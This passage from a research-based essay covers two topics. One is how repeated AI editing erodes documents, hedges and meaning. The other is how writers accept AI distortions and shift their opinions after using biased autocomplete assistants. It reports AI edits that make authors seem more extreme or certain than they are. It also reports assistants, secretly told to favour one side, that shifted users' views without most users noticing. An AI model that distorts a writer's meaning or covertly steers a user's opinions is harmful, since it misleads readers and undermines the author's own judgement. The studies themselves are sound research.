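The average loss can slow down even if no document's rate of loss changes, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the later edits were safer. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half keep 93.6 percent in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8 percent, as it was for Gemini. After ten, it is about 76 percent, compared with 72 if every document kept 96.8 percent each time. The difference arises because the documents that degrade have less left to lose after each round trip, while the others stay intact. Repeated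 edits probably explain some of the remaining slowdown, since most sets of documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits and the later round trips reused earlier ones.

The calculation shows that a model's score after a few interactions doesn't reliably predict its score after many. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

Documents mostly deteriorated in large, sudden drops, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip in which the document lost at least 10 points, and these failures account for at least 80 percent of the total loss for every model. By the end, 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55 percent of GPT-5.4's contained at least one. An author who finds no problems in the first four rounds has therefore learned less about the fifth than they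 might think.

The type of damage also differed between models. For the weakest models, most of the loss was missing content. For the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content explained only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. An author may notice a missing page, but a wrong figure in a familiar table can be harder to spot because it doesn't change the document's length.

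Most of the factors that worsened the losses mattered far more in long chains than in short ones. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 97.3 percent of a document of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 90.1 percent of one of about 10,000 tokens. After 20 interactions, it kept 91.4 percent of the short document and 59.9 percent of the long one. The main experiment also gave the models related files that the task didn't require. Removing these files improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

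The file and code tools described earlier lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 3 points, half the average drop for the models that used them, perhaps because GPT-5.4 ran code in 45 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4.1. When the researchers extended the chains to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 percent. Though the decline slowed, it continued throughout.

### How far the benchmark applies to prose

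The models did worse on ordinary prose than on code or structured records. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 percent on scientific and engineering documents and 89.9 percent on everyday ones. Documents with more small connecting words also tended to score lower. The effect is modest, but it is a disadvantage for anyone editing an essay.

However, the benchmark can't test the request most authors make, "Improve the writing style". Laban and colleagues left such edits out because they can be done well in many ways and no instruction would undo them. The edits they used often require reorganising a whole document, and splitting and merging were among the hardest. Smoothing sentences is easier to get right in one sense, since nothing has to move, but asking for it also lets the model reword everything.

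The same researchers published Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* after the paper attracted attention. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of long chains with little human checking. It reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34 percent for strong models, and under 1 percent for Python. The researchers stress that they did not measure task completion or user satisfaction. They also argue, plausibly, that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but they give no measurements of such systems.

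The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and the best models of late 2026 probably lose less. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 percent between models released 16 months apart. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark published in July for AI agents that edit documents in their native formats, found that performance still fell substantially as tasks required agents to track more steps and how one change affected another.

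*RevGuard* (2026) draws up a contract before an agent edits, fixing what the agent may change in one particular version of the document, rather than relying on the model to leave the rest alone. In a stress test with deliberately introduced faults, the contracts let none through, while coarse patches let through more than a hundred per package of documents. One of the setups failed, so the result across all conditions remains inconclusive. Such a contract would protect paragraphs the author didn't want touched, but it would help less within a paragraph they asked the model to rewrite.

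### The same request over and over

In a side experiment, Laban and colleagues repeated one pair of edits ten times instead of rotating through different pairs. After the first round trip, GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. By the end, it had kept 87.1 percent with the repeated pair and 66.9 percent with the varied pairs. The other three models showed similar gaps. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce its own kinds of error, while a model's handling of a repeated edit becomes fairly stable.

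Researchers had seen texts settle in this way before, in experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed each of 20 human-written texts along a chain of 50 model calls. Each call saw only the previous version. Depending on the chain, the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

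To see how much of the original survived, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it is), from the same property of the first:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *I* is 0 and *s* is 1, each text ends where it began. If *s* is 0, all texts end in the same place. With invented values of 0.4 for *I* and 0.2 for *s*, a text that starts at 0 ends at 0.4, one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6, and only a text that starts at 0.5 stays where it is. That point is called an attractor, and the flatter the line, the closer texts end to it.

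The pull was stronger with looser instructions, and for toxicity than for length. Texts at the end of a chain also often differed significantly from those after one call, so testing a single edit would have missed part of the effect. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and other models of that period. It measured general properties of a text, not its claims, so it could have missed a chain that kept a text's length and tone but reversed its argument.

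Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, looked at the wording itself. They had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and expected the wording to wander, since there are countless ways to rephrase a sentence. Instead, the texts began to alternate between two forms. The researchers measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

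*τ* = 1 − average of *d*(*T<sub>i</sub>*, *T*<sub>*i*−2</sub>)

Here *d* is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one version into the other, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. On longer passages, the score was 0.86 for requests to polish the text and 0.80 for requests to paraphrase it. The cycles persisted when the researchers chose randomly among four wordings of the prompt at each step, and even when they switched between models. An author who moves a draft to another chatbot may therefore get a less fresh opinion than they expect.

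This result doesn't conflict with the damage from varied edits in DELEGATE-52, because the four prompts all asked for a paraphrase, while the benchmark's edits were different tasks.

Comparing each draft with the previous one is also misleading when a text alternates between two wordings, because it shows a change every round even though the text keeps returning to earlier wording.

After many rounds of editing, a text can settle on a meaning that differs from the author's. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence presents the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as "a balance" against a bare majority. After several rounds, the text alternates between calling it "a safeguard" and "a protection", which both sound more approving than the original. Wang and colleagues found that the models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve more of the meaning, but they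 measured this with sentence embeddings, which would probably change only slightly in response to a shift like this one.

Some tasks damage a text's meaning when they are repeated. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One chain, which went through Thai, began with a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car.

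| Round trips | What the story says |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver receives a fine after slabs fall and write off a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus receives a $50,000 fine after a large rock falls from it. |
| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it. |
| 100 | A small car receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it. |

By the end, the party at fault has become the victim. Someone who compared only neighbouring versions would find most of the changes forgivable. The story is an extreme case. With the same model and set of news articles, the average rate of factual loss was close to zero through French and about four and a half times as high through Thai. Today's leading models are much better at Thai than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 was.

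Newer models also tend to settle. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had recent models make chains of 300 successive changes to small computer programs. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A traditional method that makes random changes showed no comparable effect. The study used tiny programs in a restricted language, so it doesn't show what happens to meaning in prose, but it makes the earlier results harder to dismiss as a quirk of weak models.

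### Asking for improvement again and again

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what authors actually do. They asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference, and then to improve its own versions, for ten rounds in all. They told it to make the text clearer, more coherent and more concise, while preserving every claim and number, avoiding needless paraphrase and leaving good sentences alone.

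The text usually stopped changing after a few rounds. Wu and colleagues tested the default temperature, which lets some randomness into the choice of words, and a temperature of 0, which removes most of it. At 0, the first round changed about 6 percent of the characters and the tenth changed 0.03 percent. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, this took 4.7 rounds on average, and three of the 50 abstracts never reached such a version.

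For the default setting, the average change in each round closely follows

Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≈ 0.0585*e*<sup>−0.923*t*</sup> + 0.007

where *t* is 0 for the first round. The first term shrinks by about 60 percent each time, and the second is a small amount of fiddling that never goes away. Adding up the ten rounds gives about 17 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the first round alone. So the final abstract could differ from the original by up to two and a half times as much as the first edit did, although some later changes probably undid earlier ones.

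These figures count characters, which is a poor way to detect changes in meaning. Wu and colleagues treated a text as settled once two rounds in a row each changed less than 2 percent of it and barely affected its length. In a 1,400-character abstract, 2 percent is 28 characters, which is more than enough to delete "probably" and "most".

To check whether meaning survived, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts. It rated the tenth best every time and gave all three versions full marks for technical accuracy. This is encouraging, and a model following such a careful prompt may well do little harm to an abstract. But ten abstracts is a small sample, and the full marks may mean only that Gemini's check was not thorough. The researchers acknowledge that human experts would provide a stronger test.

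*From 'May' to 'Is'* is more worrying, because it tracked a specific part of the meaning, how certain a sentence sounds. It had five models paraphrase a sentence and then their own output, for up to five rounds, and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. For radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of them more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. The share that became less certain hardly changed, so the errors were not cancelling out.

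Here too, the share of sentences made more certain grew more slowly than a constant rate would predict. If each round had raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the share after five rounds would have been 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that radiology reports may keep changing because they contain more expressions of uncertainty to remove, about 4.8 per 100 words compared with 1.5 in the scientific findings.

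Both patterns are bad for the author. The scientific sentences stopped changing, but the share with altered certainty stayed about the same as after the first round, so a text can be stable and still claim something its author never meant.

Lowering the temperature has mixed effects. It made the abstracts settle sooner, and Mohamed and colleagues found that it reduced factual errors in repeated translation. But in single edits, *From 'May' to 'Is'* found 9 to 20 percent more distortion of certainty when the models always chose the most probable next word, mostly because they made more claims sound surer. The most probable wording of a hedged claim may be a less hedged one.

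Some requests never lead to a settled text. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly improved its own written instructions. Their length stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30 percent of the distinct words were new each time, even when nothing had gone wrong with the previous version. The comparison is loose, because the model was older than GPT-5.5 and worked on a different kind of text. Still, the prompt could matter, since Wu and colleagues gave the model permission to stop, while someone who types "make this better" for the sixth time implies that the text still isn't good enough.

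### When the author reads every draft

In all of these chains, no author checked the drafts between rounds. A person who reads each draft can reject a bad edit before the next round builds on it, as an author would have done with the lorry driver's story at round 10. This should help most with the large, sudden failures in DELEGATE-52.

The author has to check edits very reliably to preserve meaning over many rounds, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each round has a 20 percent chance of changing the meaning of some sentence. If nobody checks the edits, the chance of at least one change over ten rounds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent. If the author catches and fixes half of the changes, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent. If they catch nine in ten, it falls to 18 percent.

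Small shifts in a consistent direction are harder to catch by reading alone. The person who wrote the bus lane letter could read every version carefully and find nothing objectionable, because each one is close to the version they accepted a few minutes earlier. They may also be forgetting what they first wrote. Comparing the latest draft with the first would help more than reading the latest one twice.

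Real authors also vary their requests. They might ask a model to shorten the text, then make it more formal, then add an example, then move the conclusion to the top. This resembles the rotating edits in DELEGATE-52 more than the repeated polishing in Wu and colleagues' study, so the text may not settle after three rounds. An assistant in a long chat can often see earlier drafts, unlike the models in these experiments, so it could in principle check its work against the first one. However, Laban and colleagues expect long conversations to make the results worse, because people tend to give incomplete instructions and fill in the details as they go.

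If most of the change from repeated polishing comes in the first round or two, an author who stops early loses little. In the ten abstracts that Gemini judged, the first revision raised the average clarity score from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 5, and the other nine rounds together added 0.3. The same pattern implies that text added later will change most in its own first round or two. Someone who writes two new paragraphs after the fourth edit should therefore read the fifth as a first edit of those paragraphs, even if the rest of the draft barely changes.

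## Do writers notice and undo changes they did not want?

Writers mostly leave such changes in place, at least when the edited text reads well. The main evidence comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which people wrote out an opinion and were then asked to edit an AI version of it until it reflected their view. They left more than three-quarters of the AI paragraphs untouched, and readers formed a different impression of the writers as a result. But the writers usually preferred the AI version, so it isn't clear how often they left changes in because they hadn't noticed them.

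The work consists of five studies, all with participants in the UK.

| Study | Participants | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,501 writers, 10,017 readers | How AI assistance changes readers' impressions of a writer |
| 2 | 669 writers | Whether warnings change what writers accept |
| 3 | 769 writers, 2,543 readers | Two ways of making the AI more faithful |
| 4 | 802 readers | Trust in the writer |
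| 5 | 7,996 readers | Persuasion |

In the first study, each writer responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100 (for example, that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible). They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, explained it in at least two bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. When the model received the writer's paragraph, its instructions were to "rewrite" or "improve" the text without changing its length. This condition is the closest of the three to ordinary editing.

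After editing the AI paragraph, the writer chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone. About ten readers then rated each paragraph on 29 attributes of its writer, including stance, confidence, knowledge, education and income. The researchers did not tell readers who had written a paragraph or mention AI. In these studies, a "distortion" is the difference between readers' impression of a writer from the AI version and their impression from the writer's own paragraph.

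### What the writers let through

Röttger and colleagues found that writers edited 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases. Edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so the researchers based their main analysis on whether a writer had changed anything and moved the planned measure of how much each writer changed to the supplement.

Even after editing the AI's paragraphs, writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than they did without AI assistance. They also seemed more confident in their views, more competent and more positive, and readers were more likely to think that they were white, well educated and well off. The findings are the same when the edits are left out, so on average the editing undid very little.

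The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model improved or rewrote a full paragraph. This makes sense, because the model can reuse the writer's reasons from a paragraph but has to invent them when it gets only a rating. The distortion was larger with bullet points. In the third study, which used only bullet points, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Someone who hands over a finished draft can expect less distortion than in the headline figures.

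A shift of a few points would be hard for any author to notice. Suppose ten readers rate the resident's support for the bus lane at 70 on average after reading the first draft and at 74.5 after reading the edited one. The resident has only their own impression to go on, and they already know what they meant the letter to say.

Writers also seem better at catching an edit that argues against their view than one that exaggerates it, which may be because they check for contradiction rather than exaggeration. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict what they were going to say, and many saw suggestions as template text they could alter later. A slightly exaggerated version of the writer's own opinion easily passes that test. The same people did reject suggestions that were too negative for them or didn't sound like them, and one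 participant noticed how positive the suggestions were and learned to avoid them.

### Which distortions writers objected to

For each kind of distortion, Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers in the first study to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would be happy for AI to have that effect. Writers were happiest to seem clearer and more relevant. They were least willing to seem more extreme in their politics or less open to changing their minds. About 69 percent objected to seeming more extreme, and about 45 percent to seeming more moderate.

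So writers mostly accepted a change that they objected to in principle. They may not have known it was happening, and the second study tested this explanation with a pop-up warning. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One group read that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, another read that it makes writers seem more extreme and less open-minded, and a third read all four points. A control group saw no warning.

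The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. Each warning group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect, but the result gives little reason to rely on disclaimers.

The warnings were general, however. A writer who learns that AI tends to make people sound extreme can look at the paragraph, see nothing extreme in it, and keep it. A specific warning would be more useful, for example that readers would probably place this paragraph at 85 and the writer's own version at 70. The study didn't test specific warnings, so it doesn't show that writers would ignore evidence about their own text.

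### Making the AI more faithful

The third study tried to fix the problem before the text reached the writer. The simpler method added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. This had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.08), though a modest benefit remains possible.

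The other method had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and used two reward models, which are models trained to score text, to choose between them. Both had learned from the readers' ratings in the first study. One predicted where readers would place a candidate paragraph on the scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph that the writer had written without help. If these predictions are *s<sub>k</sub>* for candidate *k* and *s*\* for the writer's own paragraph, the difference in extremity is

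*δ<sub>k</sub>* = |*s<sub>k</sub>* − 50| − |*s*\* − 50|

The system picked the candidate with the smallest value of *w* × |*δ<sub>k</sub>*|, where *δ<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between the candidate's score and the score of the writer's own text. The weight *w* was 0.688 for candidates more extreme than the writer's own text and 0.448 for the rest. These weights are the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of distortion. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70, and two candidates score 74 and 65. The candidate at 74 gets 0.688 × 4, or about 2.8, and the candidate at 65 gets 0.448 × 5, or about 2.2. The system would choose the one at 65, even though it is further from 70, because fewer writers objected to being toned down than to being exaggerated.

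The formula treats a candidate that scores 30 the same as one that scores 70, because both are 20 points from 50, so a candidate could count as a perfect match while arguing for the opposite side. This probably did little harm here, since the models were given the writer's reasons and were unlikely to reverse them. But a developer who used the formula for other kinds of editing would need a separate check for reversals like the one in the self-driving car essay.

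Choosing between candidates reduced the distortion by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4, a large improvement for a method that does not change the underlying model. The method is less dependable for any one author, because the two reward models' predictions were off by about 6 and 9 points on average, about as large as the distortion they were used to correct.

The writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own less often with the intervention (48.8 percent of cases) than without it (58.9 percent).

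### Why the welcome changes come with the unwelcome ones

Preference probably fell because the more faithful paragraphs were also less flattering. Writers had been happy that the AI made them seem more confident, clear and knowledgeable, and selecting for a faithful stance reduced those boosts by 27.3, 26.9 and 16.7 percent respectively.

Writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). When the system reduced how extreme a writer seemed, the attributes most strongly correlated with extremity fell the most.

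The bus lane letter shows how this can happen. Deleting "I think" and "probably" makes the sentence shorter and easier to follow, and the resident sounds more confident, but also more firmly in favour of the lane. Anyone who wants the brisker sentence therefore has to accept the stronger opinion too.

Röttger and colleagues think this trade-off may be difficult to resolve fully, and that developers will have little incentive to build more faithful assistants until someone does. Their figures give some reason for optimism, since a correlation of 0.52 means that differences in extremity account for only about a quarter of the differences in clarity (0.52<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.27). Untangling a muddled sentence can make it clearer without making it bolder. The selection method could only choose among ten paragraphs the model had already written in its usual style, and training the model itself might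 separate clarity from extremity better.

*Seeing Like an AI* (2024), an older study of Wikipedia editing, similarly found that models mixed necessary and unnecessary changes when they edited biased passages to make them neutral. In one case, the human editor had deleted only the word "unfortunately", while the models deleted it and made many other changes. Raters still tended to prefer the AI edits, possibly because of unrelated improvements to grammar and style. Readers who judge an edited passage as a whole can accept unnecessary changes along with the good ones.

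Authors may also benefit from the distortion. In the fourth study, readers had 20 pence for each paragraph and decided how much to entrust to its writer, expecting the amount to triple and the writer to return some of it. They trusted the AI-assisted writers more. In the fifth, readers gave their views on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it, and the AI paragraphs were more persuasive where the distortion was greater.

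These two results need some care because the researchers measured distortion as the average gap between the two versions across 20 attributes, including clarity and knowledge. A badly written human paragraph would produce a large gap even if the AI version was faithful. Part of the AI's advantage in the high-distortion pairs may therefore come from weak human paragraphs rather than anything harmful in the AI versions.

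### Is the author's draft a fair standard?

The same problem affects the main result. The first study measures distortion as departure from the writer's own paragraph, but people ask for help with a draft because they suspect it doesn't say what they mean. Someone who strongly opposes compulsory vaccination might write a paragraph that makes them seem lukewarm. A firmer AI version would be closer to what they intended, but the study would count the change as a distortion.

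The writers' own answers give this objection some support. Writers preferred the AI text in 63 percent of cases, and about half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. That is roughly three in ten of all cases, which is too many to dismiss.

However, Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writers were in their views. This comparison doesn't depend on the draft. If the AI had mainly been repairing weak drafts, its versions should have brought readers closer to the writers' answers, but AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate. This is the best available reply to the objection, and it means the average distortion is unlikely to be just better expression.

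It doesn't settle what each writer wanted, because people don't always want readers to see them accurately. The resident may have private doubts about the bus lane and still want to sound certain in a letter to the council. An edit that removed the doubts would then serve the author's intent while making the reader's impression less accurate. The writers generally disliked seeming more extreme, which suggests that this isn't the usual case, but they were answering about AI assistance in the abstract, without a particular reader in mind.

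It is also unclear how much weight to give a writer who says that the AI version is closer to their opinion, because reading that version may have influenced what they thought their opinion was. The next section discusses whether people's views really change in this way. Writers can also be poor judges of how much of a text is their own, at least when it comes to voice.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to work on texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing an AI draft based on details they had supplied. They thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. However, when measured with a model trained to recognise authors by their style, the edited drafts had moved towards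 each person's own writing but remained much closer to AI text.

The error may lie in the style model. It had only two unassisted texts from each person for comparison, and these were for different tasks, so it might have mistaken the difference between a eulogy and an apology for a difference in voice. It may also respond to features of style that people don't care about in their own writing. The edits show that participants paid attention to at least some details. They changed "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling, added religious language to eulogies, and reported correcting facts in about 31 percent of the drafts. Baumler and colleagues point out that a tool that flags the remaining traces of AI style could end up prescribing how people should sound.

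The objection is therefore right about some authors, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. A draft is better evidence of what its author meant when the author has also stated their view separately, as these writers did with their ratings. The selection method in the third study didn't use those ratings. It aimed to match the impression that the writer's unaided paragraph would have made, so where that paragraph understated the writer's view, the method would have favored versions that understated it too. This could account for part of the fall in preference.

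### When people check more carefully

The writers in these experiments had little to lose if a stranger misread them, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more when being misread has real consequences. But these writers were also unusually well placed to spot a change, because they had just set out their opinion in three forms and the researchers had explicitly asked them to correct the AI text until it matched that opinion.

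Paying people to produce good work does not make them edit AI text heavily. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had 297 people with a background in computer science edit research abstracts. Each could earn a $15 bonus if a panel of reviewers accepted their edited version. When they didn't know the source, participants made fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, and found the AI-written ones more readable. Telling them that an abstract was AI-written changed how much they edited it only slightly, which fits the failure of the warnings described above. But participants were editing other people's papers, and the bonus rewarded acceptance, so they had no intended meaning of their own to preserve.

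Doctors who sign off AI-drafted consultation notes do have a reason to check them, because they are responsible for the record. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors edited about 85 percent of the 960 notes for which the software reported a figure, compared with 23 percent for opinion paragraphs. The median change was only 9 percent of the words, though individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Doctors may have edited more often partly because the notes needed more correction than the opinion paragraphs did.

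This kind of checking can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, cites a study in which human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also reports that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. An author may likewise find a deleted "probably" harder to spot than a wrong word, because the sentence still looks complete without it.

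*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) provides the closest evidence on people reviewing changes to their own drafts. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for revising it, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. The four bad suggestions recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of the results, and an unsuitable structure. Accepting the first three would commit the student to claims or plans they hadn't made and couldn't defend.

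One group of 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and they accepted 65 percent of the bad ones. Twenty of them accepted all eight suggestions, typically in under a minute, although a note on the screen said that AI content can include mistakes. Another group of 64 students had to write a brief reason for every decision. They accepted 41 percent of the bad suggestions and were no less willing to accept the good ones (86 percent, compared with 81 percent in the first group).

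The students' reasons often had little substance. Students accepted bad suggestions with comments like "stronger evidence" and "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every bad suggestion. Requiring reasons may therefore have worked partly by slowing students down. Students who rejected the faulty interpretation usually saw what was wrong with it, while those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure more often wrote only that the change was unnecessary.

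The researchers planted the flaws, so 65 percent is not an estimate of how often authors accept bad edits in ordinary use. Still, it makes the previous section's calculation less arbitrary. That calculation gave each of ten rounds a 20 percent chance of changing the meaning of some sentence. If an author lets through 65 percent of such changes, the chance that at least one survives is about 75 percent. If giving reasons cuts the share let through to 41 percent, the chance is still about 57 percent.

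Most people would find it tedious to write a reason for every edit, but software can make edits easier to check. InkSync, the editing system in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), shows the user exactly what each proposed edit would change. It also warns when an edit may introduce inaccurate information, helps the user verify that information, and tracks AI-written content so it can be audited later. Two usability studies supported the approach for editing emails. However, the warnings and verification target new facts, so they may not catch an edit that only deletes "most".

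Making the AI sound more like the author could make its changes harder to spot for authors who rely on unfamiliar phrasing to find them. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), an assistant that drew on passages the user had highlighted while reading had 49 percent of its output accepted, compared with 31 percent for an ordinary assistant. Its users also made about a third as many edits and felt less ownership of the result. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) also found that matching the writer's style raised acceptance of suggestions, by about five percentage points, but writers in that study felt more ownership. Personalised suggestions may deserve to be accepted more often because they may fit better.

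## Do AI suggestions change what the writer believes?

AI suggestions can change what a writer believes, at least for a short time and when someone has set the AI to favour one side. In three large experiments, people who wrote about a public issue with a biased assistant later reported opinions closer to the side it favoured. These assistants suggested how to continue a sentence and did not edit finished drafts, so the results apply only indirectly to a writer who asks an AI to polish a draft. But if editing has a similar effect, even a weaker one, an author's approval of an edit is poorer evidence of what they originally meant.

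### An assistant that takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Depending on the participant, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good or bad for society.

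The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction at the start to favor one side, but when a writer argued strongly for the other side, it began to suggest text that supported the writer's view. They therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction, and may be more likely to reinforce a firm opinion than to oppose it.

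Independent judges labelled every sentence in the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large opposite effect. Some participants were probably accepting suggestions to finish quickly. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), posts written in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 towards the assistant's side. But posts that took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20, and participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

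The participants then answered a survey. Among those who had written alone, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by an average of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random user of the favourable assistant would have a more positive view than a random person who had written alone about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

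The posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as far as the opinions. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ. Still, it suggests that an assistant can make a text overstate its author's view and also move that view part of the way towards the text.

Few participants noticed the bias. Ten percent of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it.

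Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but without opinions from before the task, the study can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

### Is reading the arguments enough?

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments and includes an interview with Sterling Williams-Ceci.

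In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, though it should have worked about as well if people changed their minds only because the arguments were good. The researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from people building the AI's viewpoints into their own writing.

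That is a reasonable interpretation, but the list and the assistant also differed in when they presented the arguments. People read the whole list at once and could have forgotten most of it by the time they wrote, whereas the assistant offered one argument at a time, while the writer was looking for something to say. A fairer comparison might show the same arguments beside the text at the same moments, without letting the writer insert them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar gap with chatbots, where taking part in a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a fixed message from the same model.

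People who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. That is as if nearly half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

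The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of people with the assistant in the first experiment who accepted none of its suggested words. Because these people chose to accept nothing, they may differ from the control group in other ways. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true in the first experiment, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift harder to attribute to existing differences between the groups.

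The second experiment added the missing baseline by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who then wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant shifted towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

Some participants read a warning about the bias before they started, and others learned of it immediately after writing. Neither reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may have to appear next to the biased suggestion to work.

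Several researchers worked on both papers, and Mor Naaman of Cornell University also co-wrote the next two studies. The experiments are large and their results agree, but a replication by an unconnected group would make the findings more convincing.

### How a suggestion enters the writer's thinking

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* help explain how people can be influenced while feeling in full control. Bhat and colleagues describe "reactive writing", in which the writer's main question changes from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?"

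First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention. One participant, a trained writer, started typing very fast so that the assistant would have no pause to offer one. Next, the writer decides whether to include it, mostly by checking whether they agree with it. Finally, they make it personal by changing the wording or adding their own experience, but usually keep the idea. One person wasn't sure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is overall good for society, but the sentence still made the assistant's point.

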